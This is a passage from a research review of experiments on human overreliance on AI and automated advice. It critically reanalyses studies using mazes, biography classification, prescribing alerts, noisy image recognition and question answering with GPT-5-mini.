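| Highlighted path, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 | 29% |
| Highlighted path, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 | 15% |
| Highlighted instead of written path, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 | 16% |
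| Highlighted instead of written path, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 | 16% |
| 50 cents instead of 1 cent, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 | 28% |
| Highlighted path, hard maze, with bonuses | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 | 8% |

Maze size had by far the largest effect. Someone who accepted 5% of the wrong suggestions in easy mazes would accept about 74% in medium ones, with an interval from 40% to 93%. The paper gives no estimate for the step from medium to hard, but reports that when the AI gave no explanation, overreliance was highest in the hard mazes.

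A highlighted path reduced overreliance in hard mazes, and the fourth study confirmed this with new participants. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear effect in easy or medium mazes, although they had predicted one in medium mazes. They conclude that explanations help when a task is hard enough that an explanation saves real effort.

However, the first study does not establish that the path helped more in hard mazes than in medium ones. The two estimates are 1.74 and 0.92, and if the two groups' errors are independent, the interval around the difference runs from about −0.7 to 2.3, which includes zero. The result for medium mazes is also too imprecise to show that the path had no effect there. In easy mazes, the path could improve little because people accepted few wrong suggestions anyway.

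The written path did not help at any maze size. It contained the same information as the highlighted one, but participants had to match each word to a step in the maze, which may take as long as searching for the exit. This is good evidence that an explanation has to make checking easier to help. The evidence is slightly weaker than in a normal experiment, because the researchers recruited the people with written paths later and compared them with the earlier group.

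A third, exploratory study made mistakes even easier to see. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where the AI went through a wall. For another 15, the path turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue-path group accepted a wrong suggestion. Each of them should have seen three, or 45 in total, so the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Few real systems could offer such an explanation, because a program that can colour the illegal step blue can already detect that its answer is wrong and could look for another one. Participants may also have learned in practice that blue meant a mistake, and then had no need to check the path. Still, the result shows that people had no general wish to agree with the AI, because they rejected its suggestions when they could see the mistake at a glance.

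### An earlier attempt with Wikipedia

Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five. The explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. They saw no large effects and stopped both studies early.

The researchers' explanation is that five paragraphs are hardly more work than one, because people can skim them for the right words. In the hard version without highlights, at least 7 of 17 participants in one study and 17 of 57 in the other wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched. This fits the idea that the effort of checking matters more than the amount of material. But they chose mazes after another task had failed to show the effect, and many everyday uses of AI are closer to searching a text than to solving a maze with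 2,500 squares.

### What an explanation is worth

The fifth study was designed to measure how much people value an explanation. After working with the AI, each of the 76 participants made five choices between two versions of the next maze. One came with only the AI's suggestion and paid 100 credits for a right answer. The other also came with an explanation but paid less, starting at 50 credits. The lower payment then moved up or down depending on the choice. If a participant ended up indifferent between 100 credits without an explanation and 70 with one, the explanation was worth 30 credits to them.

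Participants valued a highlighted path 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones (interval 5 to 29). In medium mazes, they valued it 19 credits more than a written path (interval 10 to 28). A hundred credits were worth 10 cents in medium mazes, so 19 credits were worth about 1.9 cents, which participants earned in less than six seconds at the base rate of pay.

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat these prices as the value of the effort saved, but an explanation can also earn people more credits. Someone who accepts the AI's suggestion unchecked is right 80% of the time and can expect 80 credits. If a highlighted path lets that person get every maze right, they should choose it whenever it pays more than 80 credits, even if it saves no effort. So being willing to give up 20 credits doesn't prove that people dislike the effort of checking.

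The formula for adjusting the offers is also odd. After a participant chooses the explanation, the next offer is the average of the last two. Someone who chooses it every time would see offers of 50, 25, 37.5, 31.25 and about 34 credits, and end at about 33. The explanation would then seem to be worth 67 credits to them, even if they would have taken it for 10. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the direction of the differences is probably right but their size is unreliable.

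### How much checking was worth

The bonuses in the fourth study make it possible to estimate how much time checking the AI was worth and compare that with what people did. The AI was wrong in about one maze out of five, so catching its errors was worth at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents per maze with the high bonus. The base pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second. If participants valued their time at that rate, 10 cents would pay for 30 seconds of checking. With the low bonus, catching the errors was worth at most 0.2 cents per maze, which would pay for about half a second.

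These are upper limits because they assume that a participant who checks always notices a mistake and then finds the right exit. Someone who sees the highlighted path go through a wall and guesses among the other three exits will be right only a third of the time, so the check is worth about 3 cents, or 10 seconds. However, the researchers added one extra maze with a wrong suggestion to this study, which probably made the AI wrong in 4 of 16 mazes. That would raise the limit with the high bonus to about 38 seconds.

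Participants may have been able to trace a highlighted path across a hard maze in thirty seconds, but perhaps not to find the exit without one. The session was meant to take 20 minutes and included 22 or 23 hard mazes as well as questionnaires, which left less than 55 seconds per maze. A participant who cared only about money should therefore have traced the highlighted path when the bonus was 50 cents. Without a path, accepting the suggestion may well have been the better choice even at 50 cents. When the bonus was 1 cent, it made sense to accept every suggestion, because even a glance along the path takes longer than half a second.

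Under this calculation, the highlighted path should have reduced overreliance when the bonus was high and made no difference when it was low. Vasconcelos and colleagues could have tested this prediction, since participants with and without the path worked under both bonuses. But they analysed the bonus and the path separately and do not report whether the effect of one depended on the other.

The first three studies are harder to explain with a calculation based only on money. A right answer earned nothing extra in any of them, so participants had no financial reason to check even an easy maze, yet many evidently did. They may have enjoyed the puzzles, as some told the researchers, or wanted to do the job properly. They may also have worried that careless work would lower their approval rating, which had to be at least 95% for them to take part.

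A cost-benefit theory can include all these motives. But unless someone measures them, the theory predicts only that people will check more when checking gets easier or more rewarding. It doesn't specify how much checking is enough, so no amount of overreliance would be evidence against it.

A rule of thumb could also explain most of the results. People who accept the AI's suggestion whenever checking looks tiring would accept more wrong suggestions in big mazes and fewer with a highlighted path, and a written path would not help them. The effect of the bonus is the best evidence against this rule, because the mazes were equally hard under both bonuses. But a fiftyfold increase in pay reduced overreliance less than a highlighted path did, and people could have been following another rule of thumb, such as trying harder when the pay is good.

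The design of the fourth study may also have made participants respond more strongly to money. Each participant worked for one bonus in the first half and the other in the second. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this because earlier research had found that people judge gains against a reference point. One cent probably looks worse to someone who has just been earning 50 cents, although it is worth as much of their time as before. If that contrast affected how much people checked the AI, they were doing more than comparing the reward with the effort.

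A sharper test would vary how often the AI is wrong. The value of checking depends on the error rate multiplied by the bonus, so doubling either should have the same effect on someone who calculates that value. In the maze studies, the AI's accuracy hardly varied and never depended on the size of the maze. Participants who gave up on the big mazes therefore lost no more by accepting the AI's answer than they would have on the small ones.

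Participants who took the AI's answer may even have been right to prefer it to their own. The pilot accuracy of 83.5% is an average over all three maze sizes. If people solved nearly every easy maze and each size counted equally, their accuracy on the medium and hard mazes was about 75%, below the AI's 80%. The overreliance measure does not distinguish participants who gave up for this reason from careless ones.

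### Explanations that do not reveal the mistake

An online experiment by researchers in Munich found almost the opposite pattern for explanations. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against the suggestion. The highlights helped a little with easy biographies and not at all with hard ones.

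The difference seems to arise because a highlighted path through a maze wall proves that the AI is wrong, while highlighted words only show why the AI chose "professor". The same words could lead it to a right or a wrong answer. A reader who already knows the answer can see that the AI picked up on the wrong words, but a reader who is unsure has nothing to compare them with.

Zhang and colleagues also used a different kind of difficulty. Unlike a big maze, which takes more effort but has one clear solution, a hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one but seems to fit several professions. They therefore measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed when they answered without the AI, from 0 if everyone gave the same answer to 1 if the answers were spread evenly over the five professions.

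Each participant classified some biographies alone and then others with the AI. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 19 biographies that counted in the second part. Because different people saw the same biographies with and without the AI, the experiment shows how often people would have given the AI's wrong answer without its advice. The researchers' estimates imply the following rates.

| Biographies | No AI | AI's suggestion | Suggestion with highlighted words |
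|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard | 51% | 74% | 77% |

By the usual measure, overreliance without highlights rose from 21% for easy biographies to 74% for hard ones. But about half of the people who had no AI also gave the "wrong" answer to the hard biographies, so this measure counts errors that people would have made without the AI. The AI's suggestion added 17 percentage points for easy biographies and 22 for hard ones, a difference of only 5 points.

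However, that comparison understates the change because fewer people were left to persuade on the hard biographies. If the AI's suggestion never put off anyone who would have given the same answer without it, it persuaded about 18% of those who would have answered differently on easy biographies, 29% on medium ones and 46% on hard ones. People did follow the AI more when they were unsure, but the increase was smaller than the raw overreliance figures imply.

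Some of the hard biographies also have doubtful answers. One describes a woman with a doctorate in organisational behaviour who had been a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years. The AI suggested "professor", which counted as an error because the correct label was "psychologist". Someone could read such a biography carefully and still agree with the AI.

Mistakes on the easy biographies are harder to excuse. One described a woman who began her teaching career at an elementary school, and the AI suggested "professor". Such a text takes a few seconds to read, and hardly anyone gets it wrong alone, yet people accepted the AI's wrong suggestion for one easy biography in five. The effort of checking can hardly explain this, unless participants had stopped reading the biographies. A right answer earned them only one penny, which gave them little reason to be careful, but they were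 paid no more for the biographies they classified alone. They may have assumed that the AI knew something they did not.

The benefit of highlights for easy biographies is fairly uncertain. Across all the biographies, the effect of highlights varied with difficulty, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.039). Within the easy group, the difference between 21% and 13% was not significant. The experiment supports the view that explanations are of little use to people who cannot judge the answer themselves, but it is not precise enough to show how much explanations help people who can.

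### Longer lists of medicines

In another experiment, harder tasks did not increase overreliance. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe medicines for imaginary patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient had a list of medicines, and the students were supposed to prescribe all of them except one that would be dangerous for that patient.

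The simple cases listed three medicines, and the complex ones listed eight, along with more symptoms, test results and other details that might rule a medicine out. In some cases, the system correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In others, it failed to warn about that medicine and gave a false alarm about a safe one. In the rest, the system was switched off, and the students knew this. They could always look up a medicine in a built-in reference guide.

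| | Three medicines | Eight medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine, system off | 46% | 48% |
| Missed it when the system failed to warn | 79% | 75% |
| Missed it despite a correct alert | 8% | 9% |
| Left out a safe medicine after a false alarm | 69% | 64% |

The students relied too much on the system. They missed far more dangerous medicines when it failed to warn them than when it was off. But with the longer lists, they missed slightly fewer of these medicines and followed slightly fewer false alarms, though neither difference was statistically significant.

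Lyell and colleagues suspect that the complex cases were not hard enough. Without alerts, students missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines on both short and long lists, so the extra medicines barely affected their accuracy. The students still found the complex cases more mentally demanding, which suggests a task can feel harder without increasing overreliance.

The computer also recorded how much the students checked. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, found that students were about as likely to look up the relevant medicine in complex cases as in simple ones. But among those who used the guide, the share of time spent reading it fell from 34% in simple cases to 20% in complex ones.

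Part of that fall comes from typing five more prescriptions. The typical simple case took 2 minutes 45 seconds and the typical complex one 5 minutes 25 seconds. Multiplying these times by the shares gives roughly 55 seconds of reading for three medicines and 63 seconds for eight, or about 18 seconds per medicine in the simple case and 8 in the complex one. The students may have set aside about a minute for checking, regardless of how many medicines were listed.

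Checking the guide often did not help. When the system did not warn about a dangerous medicine, 46% of the students who opened the right page of the guide still missed the problem. The same share of those who looked up a false alarm followed the alarm, although the guide contradicted it. A check that catches only about half the errors is worth about half as much as a perfect one. For a real patient it would still be worth a few seconds, since a pharmacist rated most of the errors as serious and one as potentially lethal.

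In the experiment, however, a mistake harmed nobody, and the students received two cinema vouchers for taking part. The researchers had described the alerts as highly accurate but occasionally incorrect, and told the students always to check them, but the alerts were wrong in half of the cases where they appeared. Someone who believed the description had less reason to check than someone who knew the true rate, though the students still ignored a direct instruction to check.

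### A complex task and a complex check

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of 40 studies in which people made mistakes while using automated systems, helps explain why longer lists did not have the same effect as bigger mazes. It found that people can rely too much on automation even when they have only one task, typically when they are making a diagnosis and it is complicated to check whether the system is right. Many specialists had believed this happened only when people had several tasks to do at once.

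This is why it helps to separate how complex a task is from how complex it is to check the system's answer. A bigger maze increases both for someone without a highlighted path, because they have to search for a route to an exit to check it. Five paragraphs of Wikipedia text contain more material than one, but a reader can still find the relevant sentence quickly. A longer list of medicines takes more work overall, but checking an alert about one of them still only requires looking up that medicine and comparing it with the patient's details.

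Lyell and colleagues mention an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007) that fits the same distinction. People monitored an automated system either on gauges with the danger zones marked or on a display of plain numbers, for which they had to remember the critical values. They did worse with the numbers, which made it harder to see when something had gone wrong, even though the system was no more complicated.

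Lyell and Coiera compared studies that differed in many ways besides how complicated the checks were, and few of those studies tested whether people made significantly more errors with automation than without it. The link between complicated checks and overreliance is therefore less certain than if one experiment had varied only the difficulty of checking. The maze studies come close to such an experiment, because the maze and the AI's answer were the same whether the path was written out or highlighted, and only the effort of following it changed.

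The distinction also does not fully account for the prescribing results. It explains why students followed false alarms about equally often with three medicines and with eight. But when the system gives no warning, a student may have to look up every medicine to find the dangerous one, which takes much longer with eight than with three. Yet students did not miss more of the dangerous medicines on the longer lists.

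## Recognising images under increasing noise

The simulated AI in the maze experiments was as accurate on big mazes as on small ones, but real image classifiers, like people, make more mistakes as a photograph gets noisier. A group at the University of California, Irvine used noisy photographs to study how people combine their own judgement with an AI's when a task gets harder for both. Participants took the AI's answer more often when they were unsure and when the AI gave its answer a high probability, which is a roughly sensible strategy. But unlike the participants who counted crowds or solved mazes, they learned the right answer after every picture.

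### How noise affects people and classifiers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested people and classifiers separately, so the people saw no AI advice. The researchers distorted 1,200 photographs of everyday things, such as bears, boats and ovens, at four noise levels each (80, 95, 110 and 125). The noise shifts the patterns that make up an image out of alignment by random amounts, which are larger at higher levels. 145 online workers sorted the pictures into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five classifiers sorted the same pictures after varying amounts of training on noisy images.

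*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) gives error rates on these pictures for two classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-19. The table shows these rates as accuracy. The last column shows results from a statistical formula that combined one person's answer with VGG-19's probabilities.

| Noise level | People | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | Person and VGG-19 combined |
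|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 85.5% | 88.9% | 94.0% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 82.8% | 87.4% | 92.1% |
| 110 | 77.0% | 80.9% | 84.5% | 88.4% |
| 125 | 60.2% | 72.9% | 77.9% | 80.4% |

People's error rate quadrupled from the lowest noise level to the highest, while each classifier's roughly doubled. People therefore had good reason to rely more on either classifier as the noise increased, even though both classifiers got worse. If the errors of people and VGG-19 were unrelated, VGG-19 would be right and the person wrong on 89 out of 1,000 pictures at noise level 80, and the person would be right and VGG-19 wrong on 100. At level 125, VGG-19 alone would be right on 310 and the person alone on 133.

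People's errors were somewhat related to the classifiers' errors. Kerrigan and colleagues measured how strongly a person's answer was related to the classifier's answer once the true category was known. For VGG-19, this measure rose from 0.12 at the lowest noise level to 0.31 at the highest, where 0 means no relation. Some rise is expected, because at low noise both are seldom wrong and so have few errors to share. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a classifier at noise level 80, compared with about 0.7 between two people. People and classifiers therefore overlapped moderately in which pictures they found difficult, and a picture that confused one person was more likely to confuse another person than a classifier.

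*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) reports that, at noise level 125, adding a less accurate person to one or more classifiers always improved accuracy when a formula weighted each judgement by confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested how much the person's and the classifier's confidence each contribute to accuracy. Their full method, averaged over the five classifiers, was right on 74.8% of pictures at noise level 125. Accuracy fell to 73.8% without the person's confidence rating and to 70.1% without the classifier's probabilities. Considering the AI's confidence as well as one's own should therefore help when deciding whether to take its answer. The comparison slightly favours the classifiers, because each gave a probability for all 16 categories while each person gave only one rating.

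### Working with the classifier

The Irvine group then let people use the advice themselves. They trained three versions of VGG-19. Classifier A was less accurate than people on average, B about as accurate, and C more accurate. Each participant worked with one classifier and received no information about its accuracy. The advice was a grid of the 16 categories, with darker shading for those that the classifier scored as more likely.

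The pictures had eight noise levels, from 0 to 170. People recognised nearly everything without noise and did little better than guessing at 170. Classifier C had ten rounds of training. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) reports that a VGG-19 with the same amount of training, though not on the same pictures, was right on 90% of pictures at level 80 and 79% at level 125.

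The group ran a judge-advisor experiment with 75 people and a second experiment with 60. In the second, people classified a quarter of the pictures without advice, and for the rest they saw the advice together with the picture and answered once. Average accuracy with classifiers A, B and C was 56%, 61% and 65% in the first experiment and 57%, 62% and 68% in the second. Advice helped most at intermediate noise levels. With classifier A, people did better than they did alone even though the classifier was less accurate than they were, so they must have been selective about when to follow it.

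### Inferring reliance without a first answer

The 60 people who saw the advice with the picture gave no answer before seeing it, so the researchers built a model to estimate how often they switched to the AI's answer, based on the pictures they classified without help.

The model first estimates each person's skill and each picture's difficulty, which together give the probability that the person would recognise the picture without help. It assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the other 15 categories. It then treats confidence as a noisy measure of the probability of being right, so a person tends to be less confident about pictures they would often get wrong.

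For pictures with advice, the model assumes that everyone forms a private answer first. People keep it if the AI agrees. If the AI disagrees, they switch with a probability that depends on their own confidence (three levels), the AI's confidence (four levels) and which classifier they have. The AI's overall accuracy enters the model only through the classifier. The model estimates a separate switching rate for each combination, so it does not assume that unsure people switch more often to a confident AI than to an unsure one.

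A picture from Kerrigan and colleagues shows how this works. It is a noisy photograph of a bear that a person took for a dog, while VGG-19 gave "bear" a probability of 0.86. Suppose that 40% of people would recognise the bear alone, and that 82% answer "bear" when they see the AI's advice. If a is the probability of switching after a disagreement, then

0.82 = 0.40 + 0.60a

so a is 0.7. Now suppose that the AI wrongly suggests "dog" with the same confidence. Only 4% of people (0.60/15) would say "dog" alone, and if they switch at the same rate, the share who say it with advice is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.7, or 71%. People agree with the AI less often than before, although their willingness to switch has not changed.

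The model pools data from many pictures and people to estimate each rate, because it must also estimate how confident a person would have been without advice.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption about wrong answers. A blurred bear looks more like a dog than a bicycle. Suppose that 30% of people would say "dog" without advice and that the true switching rate is 0.3. Then 51% would say "dog" if the AI wrongly suggested it, and the model would give an estimated switching rate of 0.49. The model can overestimate reliance on wrong advice when people and the AI tend to make the same mistake.

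The switching rates in the judge-advisor experiment followed the same pattern as the inferred ones, with some differences in size. The group also checked the model by hiding a tenth of the data at a time and having it predict the hidden part. The predictions reproduced how accuracy varied with noise and classifier, but somewhat underestimated how much the advice helped.

### Unsure people and confident classifiers

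How often people switched to the AI's answer depended on both their own confidence and the AI's. They switched most often when theirs was low and the AI's was high. They also switched more often when the classifier was more accurate.

This is close to the best rule, which is to choose whichever answer is more likely to be right. Suppose that "bear" and "dog" are the only possible answers, that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, and that the AI is right 75% of the time when it is this confident. If the person chose "dog" and is right 60% of the time when this unsure, the odds in favour of the AI's "bear" are 75/25 × 40/60, or 2 to 1, and the person should switch. If the person is instead sure enough to be right 90% of the time, the odds are 1 to 3, and the person should stay with "dog".

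Looking at the AI's confidence mattered because people could not reliably infer it from their own doubt. The group divided the AI's confidence into low, medium and high so that each level was as common for the AI as for people. When a person was unsure at noise levels up to 110, classifier C's confidence was also low 72% of the time and high 14% of the time. At higher noise levels, the figures were both 36%. Someone who deferred whenever they were unsure would mostly have adopted low-confidence answers on the clearer pictures, and a mixture of low- and high-confidence answers on the noisier ones.

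The group reports how switching varied with confidence, but not how it varied with noise level. The results therefore fit the idea that noise increases reliance by making people less sure, but they do not show whether noise also affects reliance directly.

### How close people came to the best result

The Irvine group compared participants' switching rates with sets of randomly generated ones. Participants' rates gave higher accuracy than 97% of the random sets with classifier A, 87% with B and 92% with C. This is a fairly easy test, because many random sets include absurd choices, such as usually switching when confident and seldom when unsure. Unlike participants, the best possible policy either always or never took the AI's answer for each combination of confidence levels.

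Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, used a harder standard with 132 people who saw advice together with the picture. They calculated how often at least one of the two, the person alone or the AI, would be right, and found that people with advice came close to this figure. This is surprisingly good, because in Kerrigan and colleagues' data the statistical combination reached only 80% at level 125, where the person or the AI would be right on 91% of pictures if their errors were unrelated. People may do better than a formula because advice can help them see what is in the picture. Someone who reads "bear" may look again and find an ear, much as people recognised the solution to a word puzzle they could not have found themselves.

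Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also conclude that participants showed no automation bias, but they define that bias as always taking the AI's answer. With classifiers B and C, participants were about as accurate as the AI alone. Someone who nearly always followed the AI would be too, so some overreliance is possible. The pictures on which participants reported low confidence provide better evidence against overreliance, because the classifier was often wrong on these and participants did far better than they would have by always following it. But they could see the advice when they rated their confidence, so an implausible suggestion may have made them less confident.

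Tejeda Lemus and colleagues attribute the good results to people's skill with everyday objects, the need to rate their confidence, and the feedback after each picture. Feedback is probably important because it let people learn how far to trust themselves and the shading, but the experiments did not include a group without feedback.

### When confidence is a good guide

Wang and Du's coin experiment suggested that people take more advice on hard tasks because they lose confidence in themselves, not because they trust the adviser more. This leads to good decisions only if people are less confident when they are more likely to be wrong. That was the case in the noisy-image experiments, where accuracy rose with stated confidence. People may be worse at judging their own accuracy on less familiar tasks.

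*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) tested the link between confidence and reliance with 436 people in the United States. Participants dated paintings, identified cities from photographs, spotted sarcasm in online comments or guessed whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. Each task had 32 items of varying difficulty. In the income task, average accuracy was 70%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across items.

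In these judge-advisor experiments, participants placed a slider between two answers to show how sure they were, saw advice labelled as coming from an AI or from people, and could then move the slider. They moved it noticeably in 34% to 55% of cases, depending on the task and the label. If a person had a 50% chance of moving the slider, the coefficients imply a 36% chance for someone whose first answer was one standard deviation more confident. Advice that was one standard deviation more confident would raise the chance from 50% to only 55%.

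People's own confidence mattered more than the adviser's. The result was similar in the United Kingdom and Asia, and among 37 dermatologists who decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion. But part of this result comes from the slider, since someone already at one end cannot move further when the advice agrees with them. The analysis also adjusts for differences between items, so it mostly compares more and less confident answers to similar questions. It does not test whether people relied more on advice for harder questions.

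Vodrahalli and colleagues made the advice in the four main tasks by averaging the answers of about 50 earlier participants, with some random adjustments. This was a further weakness, because averaging removes individual slips but keeps the mistakes that most people make. If most readers take a serious comment for sarcasm, the advice will be wrong too. Participants read only that the advice was 80% accurate, so an unsure participant could not know that it was probably less reliable on such items. Advice still improved average accuracy in all four tasks, by between 2 and 12 percentage points.

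### Confidence when the advice is a whole plan

People who ask a chatbot for help often receive a long text instead of a single answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before planning each one, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. They could then request a plan written by GPT-4, and did so for 81% of events.

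Here self-confidence and confidence in the AI mattered about equally in whether people requested the AI's plan. If someone's chance of requesting it was 50%, it would be 16% with one standard deviation more self-confidence and 84% with one standard deviation more confidence in the AI. Once people had the plan, their confidence made little difference to how closely they followed it. More than half of their own plans scored over 80% for textual similarity to the AI's.

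In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive either AI plans for two events or no plans. Random assignment makes it clearer whether low self-confidence identifies the people whom advice would help. For each standard deviation of confidence, people's plans covered about 3 percentage points more of the steps in a model answer. Receiving the AI's plan raised coverage by about 12 points, and there was no clear sign that it helped unsure people more than confident ones. Self-confidence therefore predicted performance to some extent but was of little use for deciding who should take the advice. GPT-4 both wrote the advice and scored the plans, which may have favoured people who copied the advice.

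In this study, the researchers secretly removed three important steps from each AI plan. People without advice included 25% of these steps, and people with advice included only 18%. In both groups, more confident people included slightly more of them. The advice made plans more complete overall but made people more likely to miss the steps it left out.

Colombatto and colleagues' second study supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that receiving advice increases self-confidence. Average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice. Advice weakened the link between confidence before and after the task. People who started one standard deviation below average ended about 0.1 standard deviations more confident than similar people without advice, while those who started above average ended less confident. Neither change carried over to the next event that people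 planned alone.

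## Tasks that are also hard for the AI

The noisy photographs were harder for both people and classifiers, but participants saw the right answer after each one and could learn when to distrust the AI. People who ask an AI a hard question usually don't get this feedback. When they accept a wrong answer, they may have been unable to tell it was wrong, or they may not have tried. Higher stakes or a reminder to be careful can help only people who can catch the error. Others need an answer that is easier to check, or a warning about when the AI tends to fail.

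In earlier experiments, people counting large crowds could not tell that the doubled advice was wrong, while people solving mazes caught more of the AI's mistakes when the bonus was higher. The advice in both cases was equally good on easy and hard items, but several other experiments used an AI that was less accurate on hard items, or one that was often wrong on a set of only hard questions.

### Searching a map for signs of an epidemic

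Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024), in *Guided By AI*, gave participants up to ten minutes to search a map of 2,000 social media posts from a fictional city and tag those that mentioned illness. About 36% of the posts did so in the easy version and about 9% in the hard one. Once a participant had tagged three posts, an AI suggested ten similar ones and updated them after every further tag. The analysis covered 392 people. The 85 who worked without the AI tagged a median of 70 posts in the easy version and 50 in the hard one.

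Participants used the AI's suggestions more in the hard version, even though the suggestions were less accurate. On average, 57% of their actions in the hard version involved a suggested post, compared with 50% in the easy version. Difficulty had a small effect, accounting for about 1.4% of the variation in use (eta squared 0.014). Part of this effect may not be reliance, because the measure also counts suggestions that participants marked as irrelevant.

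Ha and colleagues conclude that participants overrelied on the AI in the hard version. Of the suggestions that participants accepted, 1.45% were irrelevant in the easy version and 2.97% in the hard one. Overreliance is usually measured as the share of irrelevant suggestions that participants accept. Ha and colleagues' measure can rise simply because the AI makes more irrelevant suggestions.

Suppose that 90% of the suggestions were relevant in the easy version and 80% in the hard one. Participants who tagged suggestions without reading them would then have been wrong 10% of the time in the easy version and 20% in the hard one. Based on the actual figures, the participants in the experiment would have been about eight times as likely to tag a relevant suggestion as an irrelevant one in both versions. They could therefore have read the posts equally carefully in both versions and still shown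 twice as much measured overreliance in the hard one.

Using the suggestions more was probably sensible too. On the same assumption, a suggested post was 2.5 times as likely to be relevant as a random one in the easy version and about nine times as likely in the hard one. The AI did worse in the hard version, but random browsing got worse by a much larger factor. Participants could also search by keyword, which would have narrowed the difference.

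Participants made few mistakes because checking was easy. Hovering over a post showed its full text, and anyone can tell whether a short message mentions flu. Those in the hard version also reported slightly less trust in the AI, so a higher opinion of it probably doesn't explain why they used it more. An AI that fails more often on hard tasks does little harm when people can spot its errors in seconds, but errors on many hard questions are not so easy to spot.

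### Questions on which the AI is unsure

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, the same questions from nine sources. Some questions tested reading comprehension or graduate-level science, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini was right on 69% of the 952 test questions, and the majority answer of several people was right on 50%.

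Questions that were hard for the AI were often hard for people too. The majority of people were right on 59% of the questions that the AI answered correctly, but on only 29% of those it got wrong. That left 85 questions on which people could have corrected the AI. Xu and colleagues tried using confidence ratings to decide whose answer to accept, but this raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The AI was often fairly confident on the 85 questions, so the best version of the method used people's answers on only 9 of them.

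The researchers then offered people help with the questions on which the AI was least confident. They report results for 122 of these, of which the AI got 76 wrong. Its error rate was 62%, double the 31% on the full test set, while the error rate of individual people rose only from 57% to 72%. By the reasoning behind the formula for the best weight, people should rely on the AI less on these questions than on the others. The experiment cannot show whether they did, because nobody received help with the easier questions.

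One group of 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. For another group of 59, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them, and participants gave input where its stated confidence was below 80%. The AI then combined everything into a final answer.

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
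| People without the researchers' help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People who saw the AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| People and AI with subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

When the AI was right, people who saw its top two answers were 17 points more accurate than people without this help. When the AI was wrong, they were still 5 points more accurate, but this difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 13 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the interval treats all answers as independent, although the same people answered several questions.

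Someone who used the AI perfectly would also show a difference between the two gains, which Xu and colleagues interpret as overreliance. They would accept the AI's answer when it was right, which raises accuracy, and ignore it when it was wrong, which changes nothing. The difference of 12 points is also uncertain, with an interval from about −2 to 26 if the two estimates are independent.

The rate at which people adopted suggestions is better evidence. They adopted one in 77% of cases when the AI was right and in 61% when it was wrong, so their ability to tell good suggestions from bad was limited. The 61% is hard to interpret, though. If matching either suggestion counts as adopting it, someone who picks at random from four options would do so half the time. Some of the suggestions people adopted when the AI counted as wrong were also correct. The AI was judged on its most common answer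 in 20 attempts, but people saw two separately generated answers, and one of those could be right when the most common answer was wrong. When the AI counted as wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were right 22% of the time, and those who rejected both were right 29% of the time.

Participants also failed to use much of the AI's correct advice. On the 46 questions the AI got right, 39% of participants' answers were wrong. They often favoured the first suggestion when the second was correct. Overall, they were about as accurate as the AI alone, because their losses from rejecting its right answers roughly matched their gains on questions it got wrong.

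### When a suggestion makes checking easier

The types of question give some idea of whether people could not detect errors or did not try. Xu and colleagues read the questions and concluded that suggestions help when they reduce the effort of checking. With a long story, for example, a reader who has a suggested answer knows what to look for. Accuracy on such reading questions rose from 35% to 54% when people saw the top two answers.

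On 15 questions, both suggestions were wrong and most people who saw them answered wrongly, although most people without them had answered correctly. Eight of these were factual questions that people could look up online. Most people without the suggestions had found the answers, so the errors were detectable, and some people who saw the suggestions had probably not bothered to search. But the two groups contained different people, and only a few people answered each question, so some majorities would have changed by chance even without any advice.

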